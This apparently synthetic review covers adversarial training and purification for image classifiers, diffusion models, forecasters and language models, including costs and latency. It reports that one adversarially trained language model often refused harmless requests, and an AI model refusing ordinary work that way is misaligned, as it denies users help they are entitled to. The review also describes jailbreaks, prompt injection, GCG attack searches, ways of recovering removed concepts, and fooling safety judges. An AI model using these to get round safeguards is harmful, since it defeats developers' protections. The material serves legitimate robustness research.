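# Adversarial training and adversarial purification for generative and forecasting models: robustness, cost and real-time use

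## Adversarial inputs, generative models and response deadlines

Adversarial training and adversarial purification are methods of protecting a machine-learning model against inputs that someone has altered to make it fail. In adversarial training, developers train the model on altered inputs paired with the right answers, so that it makes fewer mistakes on such inputs. Adversarial purification leaves the model unchanged and uses a second model, usually a diffusion model of the kind that generates images, to clean each input before the first model receives it. Much of the research concerns image classifiers, which sort pictures into fixed categories. Researchers have also tried both methods on models that generate images, write text or forecast quantities such as electricity demand. Both methods use extra computing, so some people object that neither suits a service that must answer quickly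 and dependably.

### Perturbations and budgets

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model's output wrong. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker is assumed to be allowed, and it means nothing without a measure of size. Under the ℓ∞ measure, no single number in the input may change by more than ε. Under the ℓ2 measure, ε limits the length of the whole change, taken as a vector. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) gives the usual definition. Take a classifier that correctly assigns an input x to class c. The attacker may pick any input z from the set

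B_ε(x) = { z : d(x, z) ≤ ε },

where d is the chosen measure of distance, and succeeds if the classifier assigns z to any class other than c.

A common budget for small colour photographs is 8/255 under the ℓ∞ measure. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so a value of 120 may move anywhere between 112 and 128, which a viewer would hardly notice. A toy classifier shows how such small changes can alter the answer. It takes a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels with three colours, which gives 3,072 values, and rescales each value to run from 0 to 1. It then multiplies each by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, adds up the results and answers "cat" if the sum is positive. Suppose a photograph of a cat scores 0.5. An attacker lowers every value with a positive weight and raises every value with a negative one, each by 8/255, or about 0.0314. Leaving aside values already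 at the end of the scale, the sum falls by 3,072 × 0.01 × 0.0314, or about 0.96, and the score drops to −0.46. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the sum by less than 0.02.

A real network is not a weighted sum, but an attacker who can compute its gradients can find a damaging direction in much the same way. The standard attack, projected gradient descent or PGD, starts from the loss, a number that measures how wrong the output is. The attacker works out how the loss responds to each input value, moves every value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, cuts back any change that exceeds the budget, and repeats. Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, writes one round as

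δ ← Π_Δ [ δ + η · sign( ∇_δ ℓ( f_θ(x + δ), y ) ) ],

where δ is the perturbation, η the step size, ℓ the loss, f_θ the model, y the right answer and Π_Δ the cutting back to the allowed set Δ. Nothing guarantees that this procedure finds the worst perturbation in the budget, as Robey points out, because it can stop at a peak of the loss that is not the highest one.

That limit affects how to read every robustness figure. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered inputs that a model gets right with the defence switched on. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right when a stated attack perturbs the inputs within a stated budget. A weak attack therefore gives a misleadingly high robust accuracy, and a better attack can lower the figure years later even if the model hasn't changed. Making a model more robust also usually lowers its clean accuracy.

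The budget is a simplification. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) call robustness within such a budget necessary but not sufficient for real robustness. For example, someone trying to fool a road-sign classifier can put stickers on the sign, which can change colour values by more than a limit of 8/255 allows.

### What the attacker knows

The US standards agency NIST (2025) sorts attackers by their knowledge. A white-box attacker knows the whole system, including the model's architecture and training data, and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe the outputs. Even so, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to fool a classifier. An attacker can also train a substitute model, attack it with full knowledge, and use the perturbed inputs against the real target. Gray-box attackers have partial knowledge; for example,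 they may know the architecture but not the parameters.

An adaptive attacker knows which defence is in place and optimises the attack against it. NIST insists on testing defences against adaptive attacks because researchers have repeatedly published defences that withstood ordinary attacks but failed against adaptive ones. In one study, Tramèr and colleagues circumvented 13 such defences.

When a purifier sits in front of a classifier, an attacker may know everything about the classifier and nothing about the purifier. *Keep It Real* (2025) therefore classifies attackers by their access to the defence. Its black-box attacker is unaware of the defence, its gray-box attacker can run the defence but cannot compute gradients through it, and its white-box attacker has full access. This black-box attacker may still use the classifier's gradients, which NIST's black-box attacker never has. Two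 papers that report "black-box" robustness may therefore have tested against attackers with different access.

Attackers outside the laboratory often use cruder methods than computing gradients. NIST describes an examination of 4,600 web pages that a commercial phishing detector had marked as uncertain. It found 100 adversarial examples, which attackers had made by cropping, masking or blurring images. Worst-case tests are still the right way to judge a defence because they set a lower bound on its robustness, but they do not measure how often a given service will be attacked.

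### Diffusion, language and forecasting models

A diffusion model generates data, most often images, by learning to remove noise. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, gave the method its standard form. It begins with a fixed procedure that gradually turns a training image x_0 into noise. The noisy version after t steps is

x_t = √α_t · x_0 + √(1 − α_t) · noise,

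where the noise consists of independent random numbers from a normal distribution with variance 1, and α_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. (Ho and colleagues write this quantity with a bar, ᾱ_t, and keep the plain letter for a single step.) The formula allows a jump straight to any step. With their schedule of 1,000 steps, the weight on the original image is about 0.95 after 100 steps, 0.28 after 500 and less than 0.01 at the end.

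Training teaches a neural network to undo this. The developer picks an image, a step number and some random noise, mixes them by the formula, and adjusts the network so that it predicts the noise from the mixture. To generate a new image, the program starts from pure noise, has the network estimate the noise in it, removes a little of that noise, adds back a small random amount, and moves to the next step. Ho and colleagues needed 1,000 passes through the network (network evaluations) to generate one image. Each pass needs the result of the one before, so the passes cannot simply run in parallel on extra processors. Faster samplers now need far fewer passes, as *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) explains, and some distilled models need only one.

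Most language models work in sequence too. They split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. These models are autoregressive, meaning they compute a probability for each possible next token given all the tokens so far. The program picks one, appends it and runs the model again, so a long answer takes many passes. Tokens are discrete, so an attacker can't change one slightly, the way they can make a pixel slightly brighter.

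A forecasting model takes a window of past measurements, such as the last 24 hourly readings of electricity demand, and estimates future values. Some models output a single number for each future hour, and others output a probability distribution. When a new reading arrives, the window slides forward and the model runs again.

The term "adversarial training" often causes confusion because some authors also use it for how generative adversarial networks (GANs) are trained. In a GAN, an older type of image generator, one network produces images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. The defence called adversarial training has a different purpose and involves an attacker's perturbations rather than a rival network.

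### Attacks on outputs that are not labels

A classifier's answer is right or wrong, and an evaluator can count the errors. Generators and forecasters offer no such simple count.

An evaluator can measure the error in a forecast directly, because the output is a number and the true value arrives later. The evaluator must still decide which error the attacker wants. Besides attacks that make a forecast generally worse, *INTARG* (2026) lists ones that push it too high or too low, steer it towards a chosen value or give it a lasting bias. A grid operator and an electricity trader would fear different attacks. Sliding windows add a physical constraint, because an attacker who tampers with a meter reading changes it in every window that contains it. With a 24-hour window and hourly updates, the noon reading appears in 24 successive inputs. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time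 Series Forecasting* (2026) observes that existing attacks may give that one reading contradictory perturbations in different windows. Such attacks could not be carried out on a real meter, and they can make a forecaster look more fragile than it is.

With images, the attacker may want to spoil what a generator produces from a picture. *Architecture-Agnostic Feature Synergy for Universal Defense Against Heterogeneous Generative Threats* (2026) perturbed photographs before two image-editing models received them. A perturbation budget of 2/255 noticeably disrupted the edits, and 16/255 reduced them to unrecognisable patterns or noise. The perturbation is meant to stop other people from manipulating someone's picture, but the same technique could be used to sabotage a commercial editing service. In either case the damage is a matter of degree, so the evaluator has to choose a measure of quality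 and the point at which an image counts as ruined.

Text is the hardest case. Attacks on language models include jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to produce content its developer has ruled out, and prompt injections, which hide instructions in a web page or document that the model processes for someone else. Rando and colleagues give two reasons for the difficulty. Harmful content has no formal definition, so no exact test can determine whether an attack succeeded. Attacks on text also have no natural budget, meaning a limit on how much the attacker can change the input. An image perturbation must be small because replacing a picture of a cat with one of a dog would not show that the classifier had failed, whereas a harmful answer is harmful whatever the prompt looked like, so attackers can use any prompt of any length. Researchers could impose an artificial limit, such as a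 fixed-length prefix, but have mostly chosen not to.

Evaluators usually use a second language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Rando and colleagues object that many judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a success, even a harmless one, and that attackers can fool the judge too. A defence that filters outputs much as the judge does can also score almost perfectly while letting through the harmful outputs the judge misses. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) adds that a model's response to one prompt is a distribution of possible texts, so a single output is weak evidence of robustness. If a prompt draws a harmful answer 1% of the time, an attacker who sends it 100 times has a 63% chance of getting at least one.

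Clean accuracy is also harder to define for language models. A model that refuses every request is safe but useless, so an evaluation must measure usefulness too, across an open-ended range of tasks. Some researchers think language models are still easier to defend than image classifiers, because the defender only has to prevent certain outputs, not get every input right. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can break a forbidden request into innocent-looking parts. Their reply is convincing as far as measurement goes, because robustness figures for language models depend more on the judge and the choice of prompts than those for image classifiers do.

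### Training cost, request cost and deadlines

Adversarial training adds computation before deployment, because the developer must repeatedly run an attack to produce the training examples. The finished network is no larger or slower than it would otherwise have been. Purification does not require retraining the protected model, but it adds computation to every request. Liu and Wei (2025), in *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, write it as two steps, x̂ = f(x) and then y = g(x̂), so the classifier g cannot start until the purifier f has finished.

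Suppose adversarial training takes an extra 1,000 processor-hours and the model then serves 100 million requests. That adds 0.036 seconds of computing per request, and no user waits for it. A purifier that needs half a second per request would use nearly 14,000 processor-hours for the same number of requests, and every user would wait the extra half second. Frequent retraining repeats the extra training work, which narrows the gap in total computing but doesn't shorten the wait for purification.

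Service time is the computing time one request needs. Response time, the delay the user experiences, also includes any wait for a free server, and it can grow much faster than service time. Suppose a single server receives an average of five requests a second, at random moments, and each takes S = 50 milliseconds to process. The server is busy for a fraction ρ = 0.25 of the time. The textbook formula for the average wait, ρS / [2(1 − ρ)], gives about 8 milliseconds, so the average response time is about 58 milliseconds. If a purifier raises the service time to 150 milliseconds, the server is busy three quarters of the time, the average wait rises to 225 milliseconds and the average response time to 375. Tripling the service time therefore increases the response time more than sixfold. Adding servers would shorten the wait but could not bring the response time below 150 milliseconds.

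A deadline is the response time after which an answer is useless or counts as a failure. The average response time is a poor guide to whether a service meets its deadline, so operators watch the tail latency, the response time that only a small stated share of requests, such as 1%, exceed. If loading a page takes ten independent requests, almost one page in ten includes a request from the slowest 1%, so users encounter slow responses more often than that percentage suggests. A reliability target is the share of requests that the service must answer properly and in time, for example 99.9% over a month. Clean accuracy also affects whether the service meets this target, because a defence that spoils some ordinary inputs causes failures even when nobody is attacking.

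Attackers can also target a system's response time. NIST classifies disrupting other users' "timely and reliable access" to a system as an attack on availability. Its examples include energy-latency attacks, which require only the ability to send queries. A defence that adds heavy computation to each request leaves less spare capacity to absorb these attacks.

*Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022), which introduced diffusion-based purification under the name DiffPure, reports that purification time grows in proportion to how far the noising goes, and concludes that the method is "inapplicable to the real-time tasks". The broader claim extends this conclusion to adversarial training and to every service with deadlines and reliability targets. It assumes that both defences need heavy computing, this computing delays the answer, and nobody can shorten the delay enough without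 giving up the protection.

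## Adversarial training: the method, its training cost and its use on diffusion models

Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to make its average loss on the training examples small. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst version of each example that the perturbation budget allows. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, write the objective as

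min_θ Σ_i max_{x′_i ∈ S(x_i)} L( f_θ(x′_i), y_i ),

where f_θ is the model with parameters θ, L the loss, y_i the right answer for example x_i, and S(x_i) the set of inputs within the budget ε of x_i. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem and the outer minimisation is the developer's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so developers run projected gradient descent (PGD) for a few rounds and train on whatever perturbation it finds.

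### One training step and its cost

Huang and colleagues use typical settings for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes: a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and ten rounds of PGD. In each round, the program runs the model forward and backward once on a batch of photographs, then moves every colour value two levels in the direction that raises the loss. If the attack keeps raising a value that started at 120, the value goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, then stays there because the budget allows a change of at most eight levels. After ten rounds, the program runs the model on the perturbed photographs with their original labels and updates the parameters. It then discards the perturbed photographs, because the updated model has slightly different weak points, and computes new perturbations for the next batch.

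Many developers, including Huang and colleagues, use a variant called TRADES. It keeps the ordinary loss on the clean photograph and adds a penalty for any difference between the model's outputs on the clean and perturbed versions. Giving this penalty more weight raises robust accuracy but lowers clean accuracy.

Each attack round requires one forward and one backward pass, and so does the parameter update. An update with K rounds therefore takes about K + 1 times as much computation as in ordinary training, or 11 times for K = 10. This count is approximate because an attack round can skip the gradients for the parameters, which reduces the computation somewhat, while TRADES needs an extra pass on the clean photograph. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million larger photographs, Huang and colleagues used only three rounds, for a factor of about four.

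Adversarially training a classifier takes a modest amount of compute in absolute terms. Huang and colleagues report about two minutes per epoch (one pass through a set number of training images) on four H100 processors for CIFAR-10, so their longest runs, of 2,400 epochs, would take roughly 320 processor-hours. The 100-epoch ImageNet runs take about 130 processor-hours. Increasing the training compute of a large image generator by the same factor would add much more. In either case, the finished model needs no more compute to run.

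Readers can still mistake GAN training for this defence, for instance in the paper on ForecastGAN. The adversary in that forecasting model is a discriminator, the second network in a GAN. When "adversarial training" appears beside a claim of robustness, readers should check whether the inputs were perturbed.

### Failure on other kinds of perturbation

The model learns to resist the perturbations that its developer generated, but the protection may not carry over to others. The 2022 DiffPure paper illustrates this with figures from a study by Laidlaw and colleagues, who trained the same kind of CIFAR-10 classifier against one type of perturbation at a time. The types included ℓ∞ and ℓ2 changes, and a spatial type that shifts pixels slightly, bending the picture instead of recolouring it.

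| Perturbation used in training | Clean accuracy | Under ℓ∞ attack (8/255) | Under ℓ2 attack (1.0) | Under spatial attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% |
| ℓ2 | 85.0% | 39.5% | 47.8% | 7.8% |
| Spatial | 86.2% | 0.1% | 0.2% | 53.9% |

Geometry explains part of the pattern. An attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 1 can change a single colour value from black to full brightness, about 32 times the change that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 permits. Training only on small changes spread over the whole image does not prepare a model for concentrated ones. Warping the image differs even more from those small changes, and training on changes to colour values hardly helps against it.

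Laidlaw and colleagues also trained a classifier against a broader family of perturbations, defined by how similar the altered picture looks to the original. It scored 30.2%, 34.9% and 46.4% on the three attacks. These scores are more even, but each is lower than that of the classifier trained specifically against that attack, and clean accuracy fell to 82.4%.

Recent models trained against one of the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 attack types keep more of their accuracy against the other, at least when the attacks are milder. Huang and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 model, trained only on ℓ∞ perturbations, kept 73.7% accuracy under an ℓ2 attack with a budget of 0.5. Their best ImageNet model dropped from 56.4% accuracy under the type of attack it was trained on to 47.6% under an ℓ2 attack. They did not test spatial attacks, under which the older classifiers' accuracy collapsed. A developer still has to guess the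 type of attack before training, and retrain the model if the guess is wrong.

### Robust classifiers in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare robust classifiers on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of strong attacks that needs no tuning. The leaderboard excludes defences that rely on randomness or optimisation at inference time, because adaptive attacks have often broken them. This rule also excludes diffusion purification, and the competitive entries all use adversarial training.

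Most of the recent progress has come from training data. Adversarially trained models suffer from robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy on new images begins to fall partway through training even though the training loss keeps improving. More images help, and a diffusion model can generate millions of them. In the results that Huang and colleagues collect, a standard classifier trained only on the original photographs had 84.6% clean accuracy and 55.3% robust accuracy. A slightly smaller classifier reached 63.4% robust accuracy with one million generated images and 67.3% with 20 million. The run with 20 million images also lasted six times as long, but doubling the length of the run with one million had added only 0.6 points, so the extra images probably account for most of the gain.

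Huang and colleagues then use the diffusion model again while training the classifier, pulling the classifier's internal representation of each perturbed photograph towards the diffusion model's representation of the unperturbed original. Adding this step to training with generated images raised robust accuracy by half a point to two points, and lengthened training by about 4% on CIFAR-10 and 13% on ImageNet. Their best CIFAR-10 model has a clean accuracy of 95.1% and a robust accuracy of 72.0%. On ImageNet, with half the perturbation limit (4/255), the best clean accuracy is 76.9% and the best robust accuracy, from a different model, is 56.4%.

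A worst-case attacker with full knowledge of the model can still make it misclassify more than a quarter of the CIFAR-10 photographs. Perfect robust accuracy isn't a reasonable target at this perturbation budget, though. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) cites a study in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levelled off near 90% as models and training sets grew, partly because some of the perturbed images fooled people as well.

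### What a diffusion model should do with a perturbation

A classifier should ignore a perturbation, because a slightly altered image of a cat still shows a cat. A diffusion model's network estimates the noise in an image so that the sampler can remove it, and it should include an attacker's perturbation in that estimate so that the sampler removes the perturbation too.

The algebra is short. Write n for the noise, so that the noisy image at step t is x_t = √α_t · x_0 + √(1 − α_t) · n, as before. Adding a perturbation δ gives

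x_t + δ = √α_t · x_0 + √(1 − α_t) · [ n + δ/√(1 − α_t) ].

The right-hand side is the same clean image x_0 mixed with different noise, so the network should predict n + δ/√(1 − α_t) for the perturbed input rather than n.

To see what the mistake does, take the formula by which a noise estimate n̂ yields an estimate of the clean image:

x̂_0 = ( x_t − √(1 − α_t) · n̂ ) / √α_t.

If the input is x_t + δ and the network still predicts n, the result is x_0 + δ/√α_t, an error larger than the original perturbation. Halfway through the 1,000-step schedule of Ho and colleagues, √α_t is about 0.28, so a perturbation of 0.1 in one colour value becomes an error of about 0.36. If the network instead raises its prediction by δ/√(1 − α_t), about 0.10 in this example, the error disappears.

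A function is invariant if its output stays the same when its input changes in a given way, and equivariant if its output changes correspondingly. Adversarial training aims to make a classifier invariant. In *Why Adversarially Train Diffusion Models?*, Briglia, Mirza and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model for invariance, and it generated much worse images. Its Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) on CIFAR-10 was 356.9, compared with 7.2 for their ordinary model. FID compares statistics of generated and real images, and a lower score is better.

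### Training against the model's own errors

*Improved Diffusion-Based Generative Model with Better Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) uses the corrected target to address a mismatch between training and generation that arises even without an attacker. The network is trained on real images with noise added, but during generation it receives its own previous output, which contains small errors that can build up from step to step. The mismatch is worst when the sampler takes a few large steps.

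Their remedy is to train the network for the worst distribution of inputs close to the one in the training data, in the hope that its own flawed outputs fall within that range. They prove that this is equivalent to ordinary noise prediction with a particular perturbation added to each input. The theorem does not supply that perturbation, so they substitute the worst one within a small radius r:

min_θ Σ_t E [ max_{‖δ‖ ≤ r} ‖ n_θ(x_t + δ, t) − n − δ/√(1 − α_t) ‖² ],

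where n_θ is the network's noise estimate and E the average over images and noise. The substitution is a reasonable approximation, but the equivalence proof does not cover it, and the case for the method rests mainly on the experiments.

The algorithm works as follows:

1. Pick a training image, a step t and some noise n, mix them into x_t, and set δ to zero.
2. Run the network on x_t + δ and measure the squared distance between its estimate and n + δ/√(1 − α_t).
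3. Run one backward pass, which gives the gradients for δ and for the parameters together. Move δ a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss, and update the parameters to lower it.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the parameters have had K updates, with K = 3 or 5, then pick a new image.

Each backward pass here updates both δ and the model's parameters, whereas PGD uses several passes to update δ before each parameter update. Shafahi and colleagues published this shortcut in 2019 as "free" adversarial training. An update takes about as much computation as in ordinary training, so the K + 1 rule does not apply. For the same number of updates, three-round PGD took 2.6 times as long and gave similar or worse images.

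The perturbations are tiny. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, the best step length was 0.1, and the first of the K updates uses no perturbation, so even with K = 5 the length of δ cannot exceed 0.4. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of an image on the usual scale from −1 to 1, changes each value by less than one colour level.

Wang and colleagues trained existing diffusion models further in three ways: with the ordinary objective, with random noise added to the inputs, and with their adversarial method. The table gives the FID for one common sampler at different numbers of network evaluations per image.

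| Evaluations per image | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, random noise | CIFAR-10, adversarial | ImageNet (64 × 64), ordinary | ImageNet, random noise | ImageNet, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 36.91 | 47.57 | 37.15 | 78.87 | 67.12 | 45.65 |
| 10 | 21.94 | 20.09 | 15.88 | 27.82 | 22.60 | 19.18 |
| 20 | 10.58 | 7.81 | 6.60 | 12.80 | 8.66 | 8.28 |
| 50 | 4.34 | 3.42 | 3.34 | 5.26 | 3.83 | 4.01 |

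Adversarial training beats ordinary training in every row but one, and the largest absolute gains come with few evaluations, as expected from the theory. By 50 evaluations, random noise does about as well as adversarial training. With some other samplers, the advantage disappears at 100 or more evaluations.

The method also improved a text-to-image model that needs only a few steps, a latent consistency model based on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Over 30,000 prompts, the FID at eight steps fell from 12.62 to 10.68, and the images matched their prompts as well as before. For a service with a deadline, this matters more than the robustness mentioned in the paper's title, because a model that makes better images in few steps can respond sooner. The experiments don't test the model against attacks.

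### Training on corrupted data

Briglia and colleagues start from a different problem. Developers collect training images from the web in bulk, some of the images are damaged, and an ordinary diffusion model learns to reproduce the damage. Their loss has two parts:

‖ n_θ(x_t, t) − n ‖² + λ_t · ‖ n_θ(x_t^δ, t) − [ n_θ(x_t, t) + δ ] ‖².

The first part is the ordinary objective. The second trains the network to shift its noise estimate by exactly δ when the noise in the input shifts by δ. Here x_t^δ is the clean image mixed with noise n + δ. Because δ is already in units of noise, the rule derived above applies without the factor 1/√(1 − α_t). One difference from Wang and colleagues is that the estimate for the perturbed input is compared with the network's own estimate for the unperturbed input, not with the true noise. This applies the idea behind TRADES to noise estimates instead of labels.

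The program finds δ by starting from a random perturbation and taking one gradient step to change the network's output as much as possible. The maximum size of δ is large when the image is mostly noise and shrinks as the image emerges, to a minimum of a few colour levels. A fixed large maximum would blur the image at the stage of generation when its content forms.

Briglia and colleagues trained models on clean data and on data with random noise (standard deviation σ of 0.1 or 0.2) added to 90% of the images. They always computed the FID against clean images. Each cell below gives the ordinary model's score, then the adversarially trained model's score.

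| Dataset | Clean data | 90% noisy, σ = 0.1 | 90% noisy, σ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 7.2 / 28.68 | 58.05 / 24.70 | 102.68 / 24.81 |
| CelebA (faces) | 3.49 / 19.83 | 54.90 / 14.54 | 96.03 / 16.53 |
| LSUN Bedroom | 9.90 / 57.13 | 53.81 / 44.07 | 95.85 / 44.27 |

The method helps greatly when the data is badly corrupted. The benefit was smaller on ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, where the FID fell from 97.6 to 83.8 at the lower noise level and from 129.4 to 80.3 at the higher one. With clean data, the FID rises fourfold on CIFAR-10 and more than fivefold on the other two datasets, although Briglia and colleagues call the increase slight. The images come out smoother, with less background detail. The method can be used without knowing which images are damaged or how, so it suits a developer who knows that much of the data is bad but cannot sort it.

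Choosing δ adversarially matters. Random perturbations of the same size gave a CIFAR-10 score of 79.21 at the lower noise level, which is worse than with ordinary training, and 68.04 at the higher one.

Wang and colleagues improved quality on clean data with nearly the same rule, so equivariance itself probably doesn't blur the images. The blur more likely comes from Briglia and colleagues' far larger perturbations. They also report that giving the second part of the loss more weight smooths the images further.

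Adversarial training takes about 2.5 times as long as ordinary training but doesn't change generation time. Using it only for the last 100 epochs avoids most of the extra training time. On the corrupted face images, this gave scores of 23.3 and 25.8, which are worse than with the full method but far better than with ordinary training.

Briglia and colleagues also claim that adversarial training allows faster sampling, because with 300 steps their CIFAR-10 model scored 37.89 and the ordinary one 224.38. The ordinary model's score reflects the sampler more than the training, since a diffusion model with ordinary training reached 4.34 in 50 evaluations in Wang and colleagues' experiments. A more convincing side benefit is that the adversarially trained model produced fewer near-copies of its training images.

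### Hostile users of an image generator

Briglia and colleagues tested their model under attack. Their attacker has full access to the model and perturbs the partly generated image at a chosen number of the 1,000 generation steps to disrupt the step that follows. The strongest version runs 20 rounds of PGD at each attacked step and averages over the sampler's randomness. With 250 steps under this attack, the ordinary CIFAR-10 model scored 57.6 and the adversarially trained one 25.9. With 500, the scores were 132.7 and 61.2. With all 1,000, they were 248.6 and 132.6, and both models had failed by then.

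The trained model resists attack much better. Its FID is 28.68 without an attack and slightly better with 250 attacked steps. The attack may be restoring some of the texture that training had smoothed away, in which case FID is a poor measure of the damage.

The larger problem is that hardly anyone could carry out this attack. Someone who uses an image generator over the internet submits a prompt or a photograph and cannot alter the intermediate images. An intruder who could alter them at every step could replace the final picture instead. Briglia and colleagues present the attack as a way to measure sensitivity, not as a practical threat, and the results are best read that way.

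Neither group tested whether its method protects an editing service against a hostile user who submits a perturbed photograph. Adversarial training might help with editors that begin by adding noise to the photograph. A perturbation δ in the photograph then becomes √α_t · δ in the noisy image, and a network with the equivariance property should treat it as noise and remove it. However, many systems first compress the photograph with a separate encoder network, which neither method trains and which an attacker can target directly. The evidence so far supports adversarial training of diffusion models as a remedy for dirty data and for errors that build up during sampling, but not as a defence against hostile users.

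### Removing concepts from image generators

Concept removal is the one use of adversarial training on image generators that is meant to defend against hostile users. A developer can fine-tune a text-to-image model so that obvious prompts no longer produce unwanted content, such as nudity or the style of a living artist. But the model often keeps the ability to produce it, and attackers recover that ability by searching for odd strings of words or for changes to the vectors that represent the prompt.

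The min-max objective fits this problem well. The inner step searches for a change to the prompt or its encoded vectors that brings the forbidden concept back. The outer step adjusts the model until that change stops working, while a further term in the objective keeps its images for ordinary prompts close to the originals. AdvUnlearn (2024) applies this mainly to the text encoder, which turns the prompt into vectors. The extra computation again happens during training, so generating an image takes no longer than before.

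As with other attacks on text, there is no natural perturbation budget to define what the model must withstand. The model was fine-tuned only against changes that the inner search could find, and users can try others.

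## Adversarial training of language models

Attackers can type anything into a language model, just as they can with a text-to-image model. To train against them, a developer needs prompts that defeat the current model. Finding those prompts takes most of the computation, so much of the research on adversarial training for text is on substitutes that require less.

### The cost of searching over text

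Because tokens are discrete, an attack on text can only replace tokens with others from the model's fixed vocabulary or add more. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 possible sequences of 20 added tokens. Gradients can be used to estimate which choices might help, but the program has to run the model on each candidate to check.

*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) reports that GCG, a standard automated attack on text, needs hundreds of thousands of model evaluations to produce one adversarial prompt. Training an image classifier with ten rounds of PGD takes about 11 times as much compute as ordinary training, but running a full GCG search for every training example would take too much compute to be practical. Mazeika and colleagues (2024) reduced the compute needed with R2D2, a method that refreshes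 the attack prompts only every few training steps. Xhonneux and colleagues describe R2D2 as the first adversarial training method to improve a language model's resistance to a variety of attacks.

### Training on perturbed embeddings

A language model begins by looking up a list of numbers for each token, called the token's embedding. Embeddings are continuous, so an attack can shift them slightly and follow gradients, as it would with an image. Xhonneux and colleagues built a training method on this, continuous adversarial training or CAT. The training set contains harmful requests, each with a safe answer and a harmful answer, as well as ordinary conversations. One training step works as follows:

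1. Look up the embeddings E(x) of a harmful request x and add a perturbation δ_i to the embedding of each token i.
2. Work out how the probability of the harmful answer responds to the perturbations, and move them a step in the direction that raises it. Shorten any δ_i that is longer than the budget ε. Repeat for ten rounds.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and update the model to make the safe answer more probable and the harmful answer less probable.
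4. Train the model on ordinary conversations too, without perturbations, so that it stays useful.

Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, give an objective equivalent to

min_θ { α · E_harmful [ log p_θ(y_harm | E(x) + δ*) − log p_θ(y_safe | E(x) + δ*) ] − E_ordinary [ log p_θ(y | x) ] },

where p_θ is the probability the model assigns to an answer, α sets the weight of the safety part, and δ* is the perturbation within the budget that makes the harmful answer most probable. Unlike the usual attack on a classifier, this one aims at a particular answer. The safety part has no lower limit, because the probability of the harmful answer can keep shrinking towards zero, so Xhonneux and colleagues stop rewarding improvements beyond a cut-off.

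The last term keeps the model from refusing everything, which is a risk because the safe answer in their training data is always the same one-line refusal. Their second method, CAPO, does not use ordinary conversations. It measures how much more probable the safe and harmful answers have become since the original model, and aims for a fixed gap between the two gains. This discourages the model from drifting further from the original than necessary.

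Xhonneux and colleagues calculate that generating one R2D2 attack example takes about 128 times as much computation as generating one of theirs, and that a whole R2D2 training run takes 299 times as much. They also found a flaw in how researchers had measured R2D2's usefulness. Researchers had used the chat template, the formatting that marks who is speaking, in safety tests but not in usefulness tests, although real users always get it. With the template on, the R2D2 model often refused harmless requests, while CAT and CAPO models refused far fewer.

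### Why perturbed embeddings might protect against text

Xhonneux and colleagues set ε between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding. Swapping one word for another usually moves the embedding much further than that, and adding words is not a perturbation of this kind. Most text attacks therefore lie outside the set that the model trained against, so any protection from them depends on robustness generalizing beyond that set.

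Fu and Wang offer a theoretical explanation. They analyse a simplified transformer that sees N examples of a linear relationship in its prompt and predicts the next value. The training perturbs embeddings by up to ε. The attacker later changes the last M examples themselves, each by up to ρ. Fu and Wang prove that the expected error under attack is at most

O( (1 + Mρ²/N²) · Σ_i σ_i⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴) ) + O(1),

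where the σ_i are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. A larger ε lowers this limit, so training on perturbed embeddings can help against changes to the input itself. The result makes the extrapolation plausible, but the true error can stay the same when an upper limit on it falls, and a chat model is far more complicated than the one in the proof.

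The formula also suggests avoiding very large and very small singular values, so Fu and Wang's variant of CAT, ER-CAT, adds a penalty on their variance. Each cell in the table's middle columns gives the figures without adversarial training, with CAT and with ER-CAT, in that order. Attack success is GCG's average success rate per attempt on 100 harmful requests. The win rate is the share of answers to ordinary requests that a judge model rates above those of an older OpenAI model.

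| Model | GCG attack success | Win rate | Training time, CAT / ER-CAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 84.6% / 12.6% / 16.4% | 76.9% / 36.7% / 65.1% | 988 s / 1,075 s |
| Mistral 7B | 74.6% / 7.4% / 7.6% | 91.0% / 15.8% / 29.1% | 933 s / 1,052 s |
| Llama 2 7B | 41.0% / 23.6% / 15.6% | 86.7% / 67.5% / 65.8% | 934 s / 1,100 s |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.2% / 3.4% / 2.4% | 86.0% / 45.7% / 29.7% | 905 s / 1,095 s |
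| Qwen 2.5 7B | 71.2% / 20.6% / 16.8% | 91.1% / 77.1% / 74.1% | 801 s / 1,004 s |
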